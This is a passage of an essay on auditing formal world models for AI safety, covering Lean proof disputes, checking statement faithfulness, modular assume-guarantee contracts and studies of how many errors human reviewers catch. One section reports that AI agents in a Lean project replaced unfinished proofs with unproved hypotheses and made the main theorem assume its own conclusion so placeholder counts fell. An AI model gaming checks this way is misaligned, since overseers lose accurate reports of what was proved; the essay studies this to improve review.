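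Within a day a critique appeared, arguing that the groups fail the condition on conjugacy classes. Its abstract describes Lean proofs of two objections and a search through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the abstract on the social network Mathstodon. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, others found an apparent error in its group theory, and some suspected that a machine had written it.

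If both sides' Lean proofs use the same standard axioms and pass the checker, they can't contradict each other unless Lean is broken. So at least one side must have proved something other than what it believed, and someone has to read the statements to find out which.

Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. They say the dispute is over whether the lemmas behind that condition apply to the groups actually constructed, and that an auditor can't settle this by reading the statement alone. That is hard to reconcile with how a proof checker works. If the statement includes the condition, correctly defined, the checker would not accept a proof about groups that fail it, so a critic would need to find a fault in a definition or in the checker. A specialist does need to judge one definition. Lean sorts its objects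 into levels called universes, and OpenAI's version of property (T) considers only objects on the same level as the group, which might leave out something that matters.

There is no longer any doubt that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed a different counterexample with the help of a public OpenAI model, independently of OpenAI's work. Zhou explains how OpenAI's construction works and raises no objection to it. Anthropic hosts another explicit counterexample, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. Each gives a single pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family.

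Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) noted on 10 September, in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, that the follow-up work had not reproduced this stronger result. They had organised reviews of all ten results, and the only review of this one was favourable. The reference site MathWorld now lists the conjecture as disproved and includes the infinite family (Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). This suggests that the result has been accepted, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the definitions.

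A second proof thus did more to settle the question than any public verdict on the 223 lines. Auditors of a world model could likewise have two teams build it separately, then compare the results. But agreement would be weaker evidence than in mathematics, because both teams could leave out the same thing, such as the ventilators.

### Whether a machine could check the meaning

Kallel and El Louadi argue that using another program to check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask leads to a regress. Suppose S is the formal statement and Q is the question in ordinary language. A proof that S matches Q needs both in formal terms, so somebody must write a formal version of Q, called S′. But then somebody must check whether S′ matches Q, which is the original problem again. The regress can end only when somebody judges, without proof, that a formal text has the right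 meaning.

They trace this argument to a debate about computer programs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people trust theorems because many others have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used them, and that proofs about programs don't earn the same trust because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this. James Fetzer added in 1988 that a formal proof relates one formal object to another, so it can't establish that a formal description matches a physical machine.

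The regress rules out a proof of faithfulness. Kallel and El Louadi also conclude that no tool can make the final judgment, but that doesn't follow. Judgments without proof can still be right most of the time, and we can measure how often a machine's judgments are right, as we can with a person's.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests one such tool, LeanTrail. LeanTrail uses an ordinary program to check whether a proof is complete, and a language model to judge whether the Lean statement matches the one in the research paper. With either of two language models, it correctly classified about 92 per cent of 98 definitions and theorems from three projects. In one case, the research paper's statement required a single constant that works for every set of numbers, but the Lean version let the constant vary from set to set. A reader found a similar slip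 in the plan for the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time when it classified a result as fully and faithfully formalised. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistake, but it identified only about half of the results that were complete and faithful. The test included only seven such results, so the absence of false approvals is weak evidence of the model's reliability. Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm each favourable verdict, but the tool would save that person time by pointing out likely mismatches.

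Ending the regress with a human judgment doesn't guarantee that the judgment is correct, because people also make mistakes. One audit in Sienicki and Sienicki's project reported an error in OpenAI's result on quantum games. Its reasoning was plausible for the formula it discussed, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

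LeanTrail had a research paper to compare with the Lean code. Much of a world model would have no such text, so an auditor would have to compare the model with the world, as in Fetzer's case of the physical machine. This is harder because nobody can list everything the model ought to contain, but easier in that auditors can measure the world. For example, an engineer who doubts that a battery lasts eight hours can run one until it stops.

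### Assumptions outside the proof

People need to check more than the review set, even when that set is correct. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof checker does not check. It includes the review set, the checker itself, the hardware, and any ordinary software that connects the proved part to the world.

Experience with verified software suggests these connections are a weak point. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions in the proofs, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

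The proof about the grid might assume that each sensor reading reaches the controller within a second. If an unverified program passes the readings along and sometimes delivers them a minute late, the controller acts on out-of-date readings. Lean Compass would show an auditor the assumption if the modellers had written it down, but it would not show the program, because that isn't part of the Lean project. Somebody therefore has to list the places where the formal part connects to anything outside it, and check the assumptions made at each one.

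People may also rely on a stronger claim than the one the checker accepted. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a space can have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different finer structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers go on to infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the difference matters little there, but a similar gap could matter a lot with a safety certificate. For example, if the proof covers one day of operation, operators who take it to cover ten years are relying on an unproved guarantee.

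### A fixed core for people to audit

One way to keep the reading manageable is to decide in advance which parts people will audit and prevent everything else from changing what those parts mean. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online platform that does this for mathematics. Anyone with an AI agent can contribute proofs, even if they don't know Lean or the subject.

The core of each Prove2Me project consists of the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and some milestone lemmas. The person who proposes a project can have an agent draft the core, but must click to confirm each statement. The confirmed statements then become permanent, and a moderator reviews the project before it goes live. After that, agents may add any number of intermediate lemmas without human review. A contributed proof must match its target statement exactly and may not introduce new axioms,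 so a bad lemma can waste effort but can't change what the main theorem means.

To help people who don't read Lean, another agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source. They then compare the translation with the source. For a statement about factorials, the translation showed that the formal version covered the case n = 0 and didn't require the two sets of numbers to be related. Such details are easy to miss in code. Requiring a click is a weaker safeguard, because people can click without reading.

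The same arrangement would not carry over directly to a world model. On Prove2Me, agents add proofs to a fixed subject, and those proofs never need human review. An AI that improves a grid model often has to add more than proofs, such as a new rule for how fires spread. That rule changes what the safety theorem means, so it belongs in the review set no matter when it is added.

A world model could still have a core if the modellers deliberately made the whole model coarse. The core would contain the safety specification, well-established physical laws, and cautious limits, such as a maximum number of ventilators in any district. People would audit all of the core, and AI systems could then search for plans and proofs. With limits that wide, many useful plans would fail, which is also a drawback of davidad's factoring.

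A more flexible rule would sort patches by what they can affect. A patch that changes only proofs could be merged as soon as the checker accepts it, but a person would have to review any patch that changes an axiom or a definition the safety theorem depends on. Lean Compass already makes this possible by listing the review set before and after a change. In the grid model, a shorter proof that the frequency stays stable would be merged at once. A patch that changes battery life from two hours to eight would go to someone who knows about ventilators, even though it alters only one character.

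## Dividing the model into parts that one expert can review

A ventilator expert can review a patch about ventilator batteries only if the model has a part about ventilators that the expert can judge without understanding the whole grid. Such a part is called a module. The plan for auditing a very large model depends on finding good modules, so that thousands of people can each read a small part and a machine can check that the parts fit together.

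### Choosing modules and reviewing them

The proposals don't set this procedure out in one place, but its steps would look roughly like this:

1. Modellers divide the model so that each module falls within one field.
2. For each module they write an interface contract, which states what the module assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.
3. An expert in the field checks that the module describes its part of the world correctly. A proof checker can confirm that the guarantee follows from the assumptions.
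4. A program checks that the other modules' guarantees satisfy every assumption.
5. Each later patch goes back to an expert. If it changes a contract, the program repeats step 4 for the modules next to it.

A bad choice in step 1 is hard to repair later. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the classic account of when a system divides well. He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly with each other. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run the others affect it only through totals or averages. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within a room but much more slowly between rooms. To predict a room's temperature next week, you need the average temperature of the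 room next door, but not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

A power grid and an epidemic are nearly decomposable in this sense, at least in ordinary times. Generators respond to each other within seconds, while infections spread over days, so an engineer studying the next hour can treat the epidemic as fixed. Over months the epidemic affects the grid, but mostly through a few totals, such as the number of people staying at home. The contract between the two modules can therefore be short. If the grid module depended on which people were ill and in which houses, the contract would be as hard to read as the epidemic module, and the modellers should have divided the model somewhere else.

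### A lockdown and a power grid

Dalrymple gives the link between these two modules as an example of what the modelling language should handle, because a lockdown changes the pattern of electricity demand. The details and numbers below are invented.

The epidemic module tracks infections and imposes a lockdown when hospital beds run short. It guarantees that h, the share of people at home at midday, stays between 0.3 and 0.9. The grid module guarantees a stable supply on the assumption that midday demand D stays between 2.4 and 5 gigawatts. Demand can be too low as well as too high, because on a sunny day with little demand the operators may have to switch off the large generators that keep the frequency steady. A short formula connects the modules. Closed offices and factories save more power than occupied homes add, so demand falls as people stay in:

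```
D  =  3.0 − 1.5 × (h − 0.3)   gigawatts
```

At h = 0.9 this gives 2.1 gigawatts, below the grid module's lower limit of 2.4. The program rejects the combination and reports h = 0.9 as a counterexample. Both experts may have done their work well. The epidemiologist had no reason to know about the limit, and the engineer had tested the module on years without a lockdown.

The engineers can remove the conflict by extending the grid module to cover demand down to 2.0 gigawatts, which takes new work and a new review. Alternatively, somebody can change 0.9 to 0.7 in the epidemic module's guarantee, since h = 0.7 gives exactly 2.4 gigawatts. The program accepts either change if the changed module's proof still holds, and a modeller can make the epidemic module's proof hold by assuming that fewer people obey the lockdown. The contracts would then be compatible, but the model would be wrong if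 a strict lockdown really keeps 85 per cent of people at home.

Experts who each review one module can miss a pathway that neither module contains, however carefully they read. The grid module uses a repair time of four hours after a fault, taken from ten ordinary years. In a bad wave of infection, a third of the control-room and repair staff fall ill and repairs take twelve hours. Patients on ventilators die because their batteries last only eight. The epidemiologist finds nothing wrong with the infections, and the engineer finds that four hours matches the records. The contracts between the modules also fit, because the only quantity that passes from the epidemic to the grid is the share of people at home.

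An auditor might still find this pathway by asking the engineer what has to be true for repairs to take four hours. The engineer could then add an assumption that at least 80 per cent of staff are at work, and the program would report that no module guarantees it. Contracts can expose a missing pathway once somebody has thought of one end of it.

### How guarantees combine

The logic behind step 4 is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced for checking programs in parts. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general version of it with ARIA funding. In the simplest case a module has a state s and receives an input i. The function u gives its next state, and v gives what the other modules can observe. Write φ for "the state is safe", α for the assumption about inputs and γ for the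 guarantee about what others observe. The module meets its contract if

```
φ(s) ∧ α(i)  ⇒  φ(u(s, i))
φ(s)         ⇒  γ(v(s))
```

In words, a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and in a safe state the module's output satisfies its guarantee. For two modules joined together, the wiring between them must also pass a test. Leaving out the formulas that translate one module's output into the other's input, the test is

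```
γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ α  ⇒  α₁ ∧ α₂
γ₁ ∧ γ₂      ⇒  γ
```

where α and γ without numbers belong to the combined system. Capucci and Myers prove that if the modules and the wiring all pass, the combined system meets its own contract. In the lockdown example the top line failed, because "at most 90 per cent at home" doesn't imply "at least 2.4 gigawatts".

The rule works even when modules depend on each other. A long power cut can close clinics and spoil vaccines, so the epidemic module may need a guarantee from the grid module, while the grid module needs one from the epidemic module. This circular dependence is sound because each guarantee depends only on the present state and each input affects only the next one. If both modules start in safe states, both guarantees hold, so both assumptions hold and both next states are safe. The same argument then applies at each later step. In *Compositional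 Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) call designing such contracts much harder than using ones already given, especially when the reasoning is circular.

Capucci and Myers also treat stability, where a system may be pushed away from its balance but has to return. Let φ now be a number that measures how far the system is from balance, zero only at the balance itself, and let a be the disturbance from outside. Engineers call φ a Lyapunov function if

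```
rate of change of φ  ≤  α(a) − κ(φ)
```

where α and κ are zero at zero and κ grows with φ. Without a disturbance φ shrinks, and with a bounded one it stays bounded. When modules are joined, the output of one becomes a disturbance to another, which uses up some of the shrinking. The paper's name for the amount used is slack, and successive amounts add. The result carries over to the whole only if some shrinking remains. If φ would naturally shrink at a rate equal to its own size, and two connections each use up 40 per cent of that, 20 per cent is left. With a third such connection the proof fails, although the real system might still be stable.

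Another rule in the paper applies when a detailed model matches a simpler one step by step once the extra detail is ignored. A safety certificate for the simpler model then carries over to the detailed one. This reduces proof work more than reading, because the review set for a theorem about the detailed model still includes that model.

In 2024 Dalrymple listed as an open question whether safety proofs for components could be combined into one for the whole system. They now can be, under the stated conditions, for proofs that a system is stable or stays in safe states. The ARIA specification is harder because it limits a probability, and Capucci and Myers leave both practical software and their planned extension to probabilistic certificates to later work. In the meantime, modellers can get a crude bound on the whole system's probability of failure by adding the probabilities that each module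 breaks its guarantee. Dividing ARIA's limit equally among 1,000 modules allows each a probability of one in ten million, the same as the error allowed per step over a thousand time steps.

### Recording reviews, deference and disagreement

The version-control system in davidad's 2022 plan would record deference and disagreement as well as approvals. Two invented entries show why that matters.

| Patch | Approved by | Deferred to a colleague | Disagreement |
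|---|---|---|---|
| The grid module accepts demand down to 2.0 GW | grid engineer | how low demand can fall in a lockdown (epidemiologist) | none |
| A new formula converts the share at home into demand | epidemiologist | how much power people use at home (grid engineer) | an economist expects higher demand from home working |

Each patch has an approval, but nobody has checked the formula. The engineer relied on the epidemiologist for the lowest demand, and the epidemiologist relied on the engineer for the power use that determines it. An ordinary record of approvals would not show this. If the record also includes deferrals, a program can search for loops and for questions that everyone deferred. The economist's objection is useful too, because the modellers could keep both formulas in a credal set and require the proof to hold for each.

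The same table shows that the aim of having one domain expert understand each patch cannot always be met. One expert can understand a change inside the grid module, but the formula that turns behaviour into demand involves at least two fields, as does almost every connection between modules. Patches to these need joint review by people who can question each other's assumptions.

Some of the modelling software already exists. *Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and SemanticModels* (2020) describes epidemic models assembled from separate infection and recovery parts. Two models can differ only in their recovery part, so a reviewer who knows one can go straight to that part of the other. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) reports that later tools let different experts build models of subsystems and then combine them, or subdivide a population without rewriting the model by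 hand. ModelCollab, described in *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), lets several people edit stock-and-flow diagrams together in a web browser. CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a newer collaborative environment for formal models.

ARIA's Technical Area 1, which funds theory, infrastructure and tools for human review, had committed all its money by May 2026. Ammann describes a planned store in which models, specifications and proofs are structured objects rather than text files. The store would keep abandoned branches to record how the model developed, and it would identify the constraint broken when two changes conflict. This would help auditors. For example, one team might redefine demand as a daily average while another adds a safety rule that needs the midday figure. The changes are on different lines, so a system that compares text would merge them. A system that records what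 each quantity means could block the merge, provided somebody has written the time of day into the definition. Ammann presents these features as goals, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Sound patches and a drifting theorem

A model can be unsound even if people review every patch, because changes that each look reasonable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The best-documented case is a 126,367-line Lean proof that AI agents wrote in 63 days under human supervision, described by Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. The theorem concerns a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate, and it is one of the main steps towards a famous result about what such a referee can verify.

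Agents proposed changes, and review agents compared them with the published paper. Agents marked missing proofs with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a temporary placeholder. The project also kept a list that matched the paper's claims to Lean statements. On 29 April only one placeholder remained, but 114 of the 283 statements on the list were still unsettled, so the placeholder count was an incomplete measure of progress.

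Agents had replaced the missing work with hypotheses. An agent that couldn't construct an object a lemma needed could add the assumption that the object exists. The lemma then compiled without a placeholder, but whoever used it had to supply the object or pass the assumption on. In mid-April the same thing happened to the main theorem, which took as an input a bundle of assumptions that contained the theorem's own conclusion. Lean accepted the proof because any statement implies itself.

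Other faults did not show up when each file compiled on its own. The two provers each hold half of a quantum system, but an early version had both acting on the same half. An early version of a lemma about approximating measurements produced objects in an unrelated one-dimensional space, so the next stage of the argument couldn't use the lemma, even though its proof was valid.

On 8 May the supervisors rejected a patch that would have removed the last placeholder by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. One of the original paper's authors then spent two days comparing nine statements with the paper, starting from the main theorem and working down. From 11 May agents had to restore the paper's statements even where this brought placeholders back. The number of placeholders rose from one to ten, then fell to zero on 23 May. Lu and colleagues also added a program that flags suspicious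 hypotheses, which flagged 63 in the 6 May version.

This happened despite 21,651 review comments and reports, more than half of them about the mathematics and its agreement with the paper. Lu and colleagues conclude that reviewers have to look at the structure of the whole argument as well as at single changes, and that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias towards whatever compiles locally.

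Fitting the parts together also exposed errors in the published proof. The paper required a sampling number k to be at least md, where m and d describe the size of the problem, but a later step needed k to be at least 400md. Contracts are meant to catch this kind of mismatch, and this example shows that they can catch one that human readers have missed.

A world model could drift in a similar way. A modeller who can't prove that the grid survives a strict lockdown may add the assumption that lockdowns are mild. A month later, another patch may define "mild" a little more narrowly. Each reviewer compares the new version with the last one and sees a small change. A program can help by flagging every patch that strengthens an assumption or weakens a guarantee, and auditors can compare the current contracts with the ones they approved a year ago. The mathematicians could return to a published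 paper, but auditors of a world model would often have only an earlier version of the same model, so they would also need to return to the evidence about real lockdowns.

### Fuzzy modularity in climate models

This approach assumes that someone can judge a module separately from the rest. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, the philosophers of science Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that this may be impossible in large simulations. They discuss global climate models, which combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and clouds, and claim that scientists can't work out how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

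They give three reasons. First, the sub-models interact continuously while the simulation runs, so its output isn't a sum of separate results. They therefore call the modularity "fuzzy", and O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, quotes them as saying that it "does not break down a complex system into separately manageable pieces". Second, programmers add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the current version of the whole model but may be wrong anywhere else. Third, later parts come to depend on the kludges, which makes the kludges hard to remove. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard later added tuning, the adjustment of parameters until the output fits observations, and argued that such techniques are to some extent unavoidable.

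For an audit, tuning is probably the worst of these. Suppose the grid module understates how often lines fail, and the modellers adjust the demand formula until the whole model gives the right number of past blackouts. The two errors now cancel, so a reviewer who corrects the demand formula makes the model match past blackouts less well, and may be told to restore the error.

O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do trace errors to particular parts. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research was too hot with new emissions data, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem to the way it formed clouds. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 atmospheric models, some of which implied that the ocean carried heat the wrong way across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the models'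 cloud effects with values based on observations, the implied direction was correct. The old rule of changing only one thing at a time helps in such work.

He also offers another explanation for the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite. The failures came mostly from projects that compared dozens of models, which differed in many ways at once and whose details only their own developers knew. On this view, the failures were due as much to knowledge being scattered among developers as to tangled code.

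The examples convince me that people can sometimes trace an error to its source, contrary to the strong claim that nobody ever can. They give less support to module review. In each case scientists saw that an output was wrong and then searched for the cause, whereas an auditor has to approve a module before anything has gone wrong, and for rare disasters there may be no observations to check it against. The point about scattered knowledge worries me more, because the procedure deliberately scatters knowledge by giving each expert one module.

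Replacing parts one at a time has limits too. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (Castillo Brache, 2022) discusses recent climate models that predicted implausibly strong warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Tests of this kind pointed to the new cloud sub-models as the cause, although they were more realistic than the old ones. The new sub-models made the overall predictions worse, possibly because the old ones had been compensating for errors elsewhere.

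One advantage of a world model is that its builders could forbid tuning across modules. They would fit the rate of line failures only to records of line failures, and the demand formula only to records of demand. If the whole model then failed to reproduce past blackouts, they would have to find the reason or widen the credal sets. The model would forecast less sharply than a tuned one, but a safety proof can tolerate that more easily than a weather forecast can. The modules would still interact, but tuning one could no longer mask an error in another.

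### Which couplings a contract can settle

Whether a contract can deal with a connection between two modules depends mostly on whether the connection has a name in the model.

| Coupling | Example | Can a contract settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a lockdown pushes demand below the grid's limit | yes, by calculation |
| Units and timing | one module gives a daily average, the other needs midday | yes, if both contracts state them |
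| Feedback | power cuts close clinics, which prolongs the lockdown | yes, if the wiring passes its test |
| Common cause | a heatwave strains the grid and fills the hospitals | only if both modules take the weather from the same source |
| Meaning | "at home" includes care homes in one module and not in the other | no, people have to compare the definitions |
| Compensating errors | the demand formula hides a wrong failure rate | no, because the contracts still fit |
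| Absent pathway | illness among repair crews | no, until somebody states the assumption |

Ignoring a common cause can make a probability bound far too low. If grid overloads and full hospitals each happen on one day in a hundred, modules that treat them as independent give a probability of one in ten thousand that both happen on the same day. If heatwaves cause both, the true probability could be close to one in a hundred.

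To search for absent pathways, auditors could ask, for every pair of modules, whether one might affect the other in a way the model leaves out. A model with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs. At half an hour each, that is about 250,000 hours, or 125 people working for a year. A project of the size that davidad imagined could manage this, but the deaths in the lockdown example involved three modules: the epidemic, the repair crews and the ventilators. There are more than 166 million groups of three, so people would have to choose which to examine, and they would naturally choose those where they already suspected a connection.

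## How many errors readers find and how long reading takes

Dividing a model into modules helps only if readers notice the errors in them. In experiments, readers miss many errors even when the texts are short and they know there are errors to find. These experiments used spreadsheets, ordinary programs and rules for a robot, not world models.

### Judging whether rules are safe

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults a task much like an auditor's. A robot playing capture the flag on a small grid must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. The rules for its movements are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "at every moment in this interval" and "at some moment in this interval". Each participant judged 30 sets of rules, deciding for each set whether every path that obeys the rules wins the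 game, some path that obeys them loses, or no path can obey them.

An invented example shows why this is hard. F means "at some moment", and the brackets give the time steps:

```
F[0,20] (robot at flag)  ∧  F[0,30] (robot at home)
```

The rule requires the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and to be home at some point within 30. A robot that starts at home meets the second requirement at step 0, so it may walk to the flag and stay there. A reader who imagines one sensible path will approve the rule, because that path wins. To reject the rule, the reader has to look for a path that the rule allows but that loses. Auditors of a world model have the same job when they check whether a definition allows something it should exclude.

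Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50 per cent they would have scored by always answering "valid", since half of the cases were valid. Participants did lean towards "valid". They were mostly right about valid rules and mostly wrong about rules that allowed the robot to lose, which are the ones an audit is meant to catch.

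Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the results. Participants saw rules as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and they preferred the English but did no better with it. Longer rules were not detectably harder, though none had more than 49 symbols. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A team therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which modules need rechecking.

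Most of the participants came from the general public, learned the logic in the same session and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores. They were not professional auditors. A physician reading a module about ventilators would at least know the subject. The 45 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how an audit team would perform. It is better evidence against the common belief that a formal text must be easy for people to judge because it has one exact meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

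### Knowing what a line means and what it allows

Readers do better when they only have to say what a formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers on linear temporal logic, an older relative of the robot language. The study began after two of them heard a research talk introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. When translating short formulas into English, students got 23 or 24 per cent wrong, depending on the year, and researchers, who had all used the logic before, got 15 per cent wrong. Both groups did much worse when translating English into formulas, where students got 47 per cent wrong and researchers 28 per cent. This slightly favours having people read formulas that machines have written.

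Many of the errors were misconceptions, which recur from person to person, rather than slips. One of the most common involved formulas of this kind, where X means "at the next step":

```
red  ⇒  X X X red
```

One formula means that if the light is red now, it will be red three steps from now. Without an explicit "always", it applies only to the first moment, but many people took it to apply at every moment. In a grid model, a rule that a repair crew arrives within four hours of a fault would, if it lacked the "always", cover only a fault at the very start. An auditor with this misconception would think the rule was correct, and so would a colleague who shared it. In one round, about half of the 57 students forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually.

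Together, the two experiments suggest that people work out what a line means more easily than what it allows, although the participants and languages differed. Siu and colleagues cite an older study that found the same pattern in a single group of students reading Z, another specification language. The students correctly identified 89 per cent of the symbols, but correctly interpreted only 79 per cent of the logical implications and 63 per cent of the incomplete operations.

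They also describe experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z. When a formal text referred to real things, these readers fell back on everyday reasoning about them. This supports Wentworth's worry about misleading names.

### Making readers show their work

Siu and other colleagues then tried to improve on the 45 per cent in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). The game was similar, but the rules were longer and the only answers were valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw paths before they answered. Participants in these groups needed three paths that obeyed the rules and won to approve the rules, or one that obeyed them and lost to reject them. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

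| Group | Correct answers | Minutes for ten sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 |

Drawing took about twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, while the classroom studies that find large benefits from active learning usually last a semester or more.

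Participants who approved unsafe rules had often drawn paths that did obey them. They understood the rules well enough to produce good examples but did not go on to look for bad ones. One participant looked for bad ones by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good habit for an auditor. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and having software show readers the edge cases.

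### Planted errors in spreadsheets

Much of a spreadsheet, like much of a world model, consists of ordinary facts and assumptions. Experimenters can plant errors in a spreadsheet and measure the detection rate, which is the share of errors that one reviewer finds in one pass.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people checking spreadsheets found an average of 60 per cent of the errors, over nine experiments with more than a thousand participants. For single inspectors reading program code, it gives 20 to 40 per cent. People are much more reliable when building spreadsheets than when checking them. In 14 laboratory studies, they got only 3.9 per cent of cells wrong.

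Detection rates differ widely from one error to another, which the averages don't show. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 per cent of them caught even the simplest error, half of the errors had detection rates below 40 per cent, and three had rates below 10 per cent. Nobody found all 14. Panko considers omissions especially dangerous because readers rarely notice them. This is a problem for world models because proof checkers miss omissions too.

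In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, people who knew spreadsheets well finished sooner than people who didn't but found no more errors. Accountants found slightly more errors than business students. This weakly supports choosing auditors who know the subject over auditors who know the notation, but auditing a world model would require both kinds of knowledge.

### How fast people can read

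Software engineers have measured reading speed for decades, mainly through formal inspection, a method Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. Several people study a module alone, then go through it together line by line. According to the usual advice, summarised in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007), sessions should last no more than two hours, because attention fades, and modules usually have 200 to 400 lines, which means a speed of 100 to 200 lines an hour.

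Inspectors who read faster find fewer errors. In data from Basili and Perricone, inspectors found errors in 1.6 per cent of lines when reading 50 lines an hour and in 0.6 per cent when reading 200. Russell reported a fall from 3.7 per cent at 150 lines an hour to 0.8 per cent at 750. Speed may not explain all of this drop, since people read simple code faster and it probably has fewer errors. But the drop is steep, and it starts at speeds that engineers recommend.

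Formal definitions may well take longer to read than code. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, participants who only read the rules spent about two minutes on each set and were still wrong nearly four times in ten, even though no set was longer than 97 symbols. Most of these participants were beginners, so the comparison is rough.

### The cost of reading everything

Two formulas give a first estimate of what an audit would cost and what it would miss:

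```
hours of reading   =  k × N / r
errors left        =  E × (1 − p)ᵏ
```

N is the number of lines, k the number of people who read each line, and r the number of lines a person reads in an hour. E is the initial number of errors and p is the detection rate. The second formula assumes that readers miss errors independently, so a reader is as likely to see an error that another reader missed as any other error.

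If a world model has 10 million lines and three people read each one, as davidad said happens at Google, reading it at 200 lines an hour takes 150,000 hours, or about 94 people working 1,600 hours each for a year. At a more careful 50 lines an hour, it takes 375 people for a year. A project on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider could afford either, if that many qualified people exist. These figures exclude time for meetings, corrections, learning the language and rereading the model after it changes.

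Suppose the model contains 10,000 errors, one per thousand lines. Panko cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines for programs that have been through several rounds of testing, so this model is fairly clean. If p is 0.5, three readers leave 10,000 × 0.5³ = 1,250 errors.

But Anderson's experiment shows that some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose instead that each reader finds any given error with probability 0.9 if it is in the easy half and 0.1 if it is in the hard half. The average is still 0.5, but three readers together now miss 5 of the easy errors and 3,645 of the hard ones.

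| Readers per line | Hours | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 1,250 | 3,650 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 313 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 10 | 1,743 |

Measuring the average detection rate can't distinguish the two cases, because they look the same with one reader. After ten readers, 10 errors remain in the first case and more than 1,700 in the second. Reducing the second number below 1,250 takes 14 readers per line.

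### Shared blind spots

The hard errors in this example are shared blind spots, which most reviewers miss for the same reason. The theory of shared blind spots comes from work on N-version programming, which engineers proposed in the 1970s. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote among the results. Voting works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams that never communicate will tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

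The same mathematics applies to readers. Write m(e) for the probability that a randomly chosen reader misses error e, and m̄ for the average of m over all the errors. The probability that two readers both miss an error is then

```
P(both miss)  =  average of m(e)²  =  m̄²  +  variance of m
```

The first term is the share of errors that both readers would miss if their misses were independent. The second term is a variance, which can't be negative, so uneven difficulty always raises the share that both miss. In the example, m is 0.1 for half of the errors and 0.9 for the other half, which gives a variance of 0.16. Both readers miss 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41 per cent, of the errors, compared with 25 per cent under independence.

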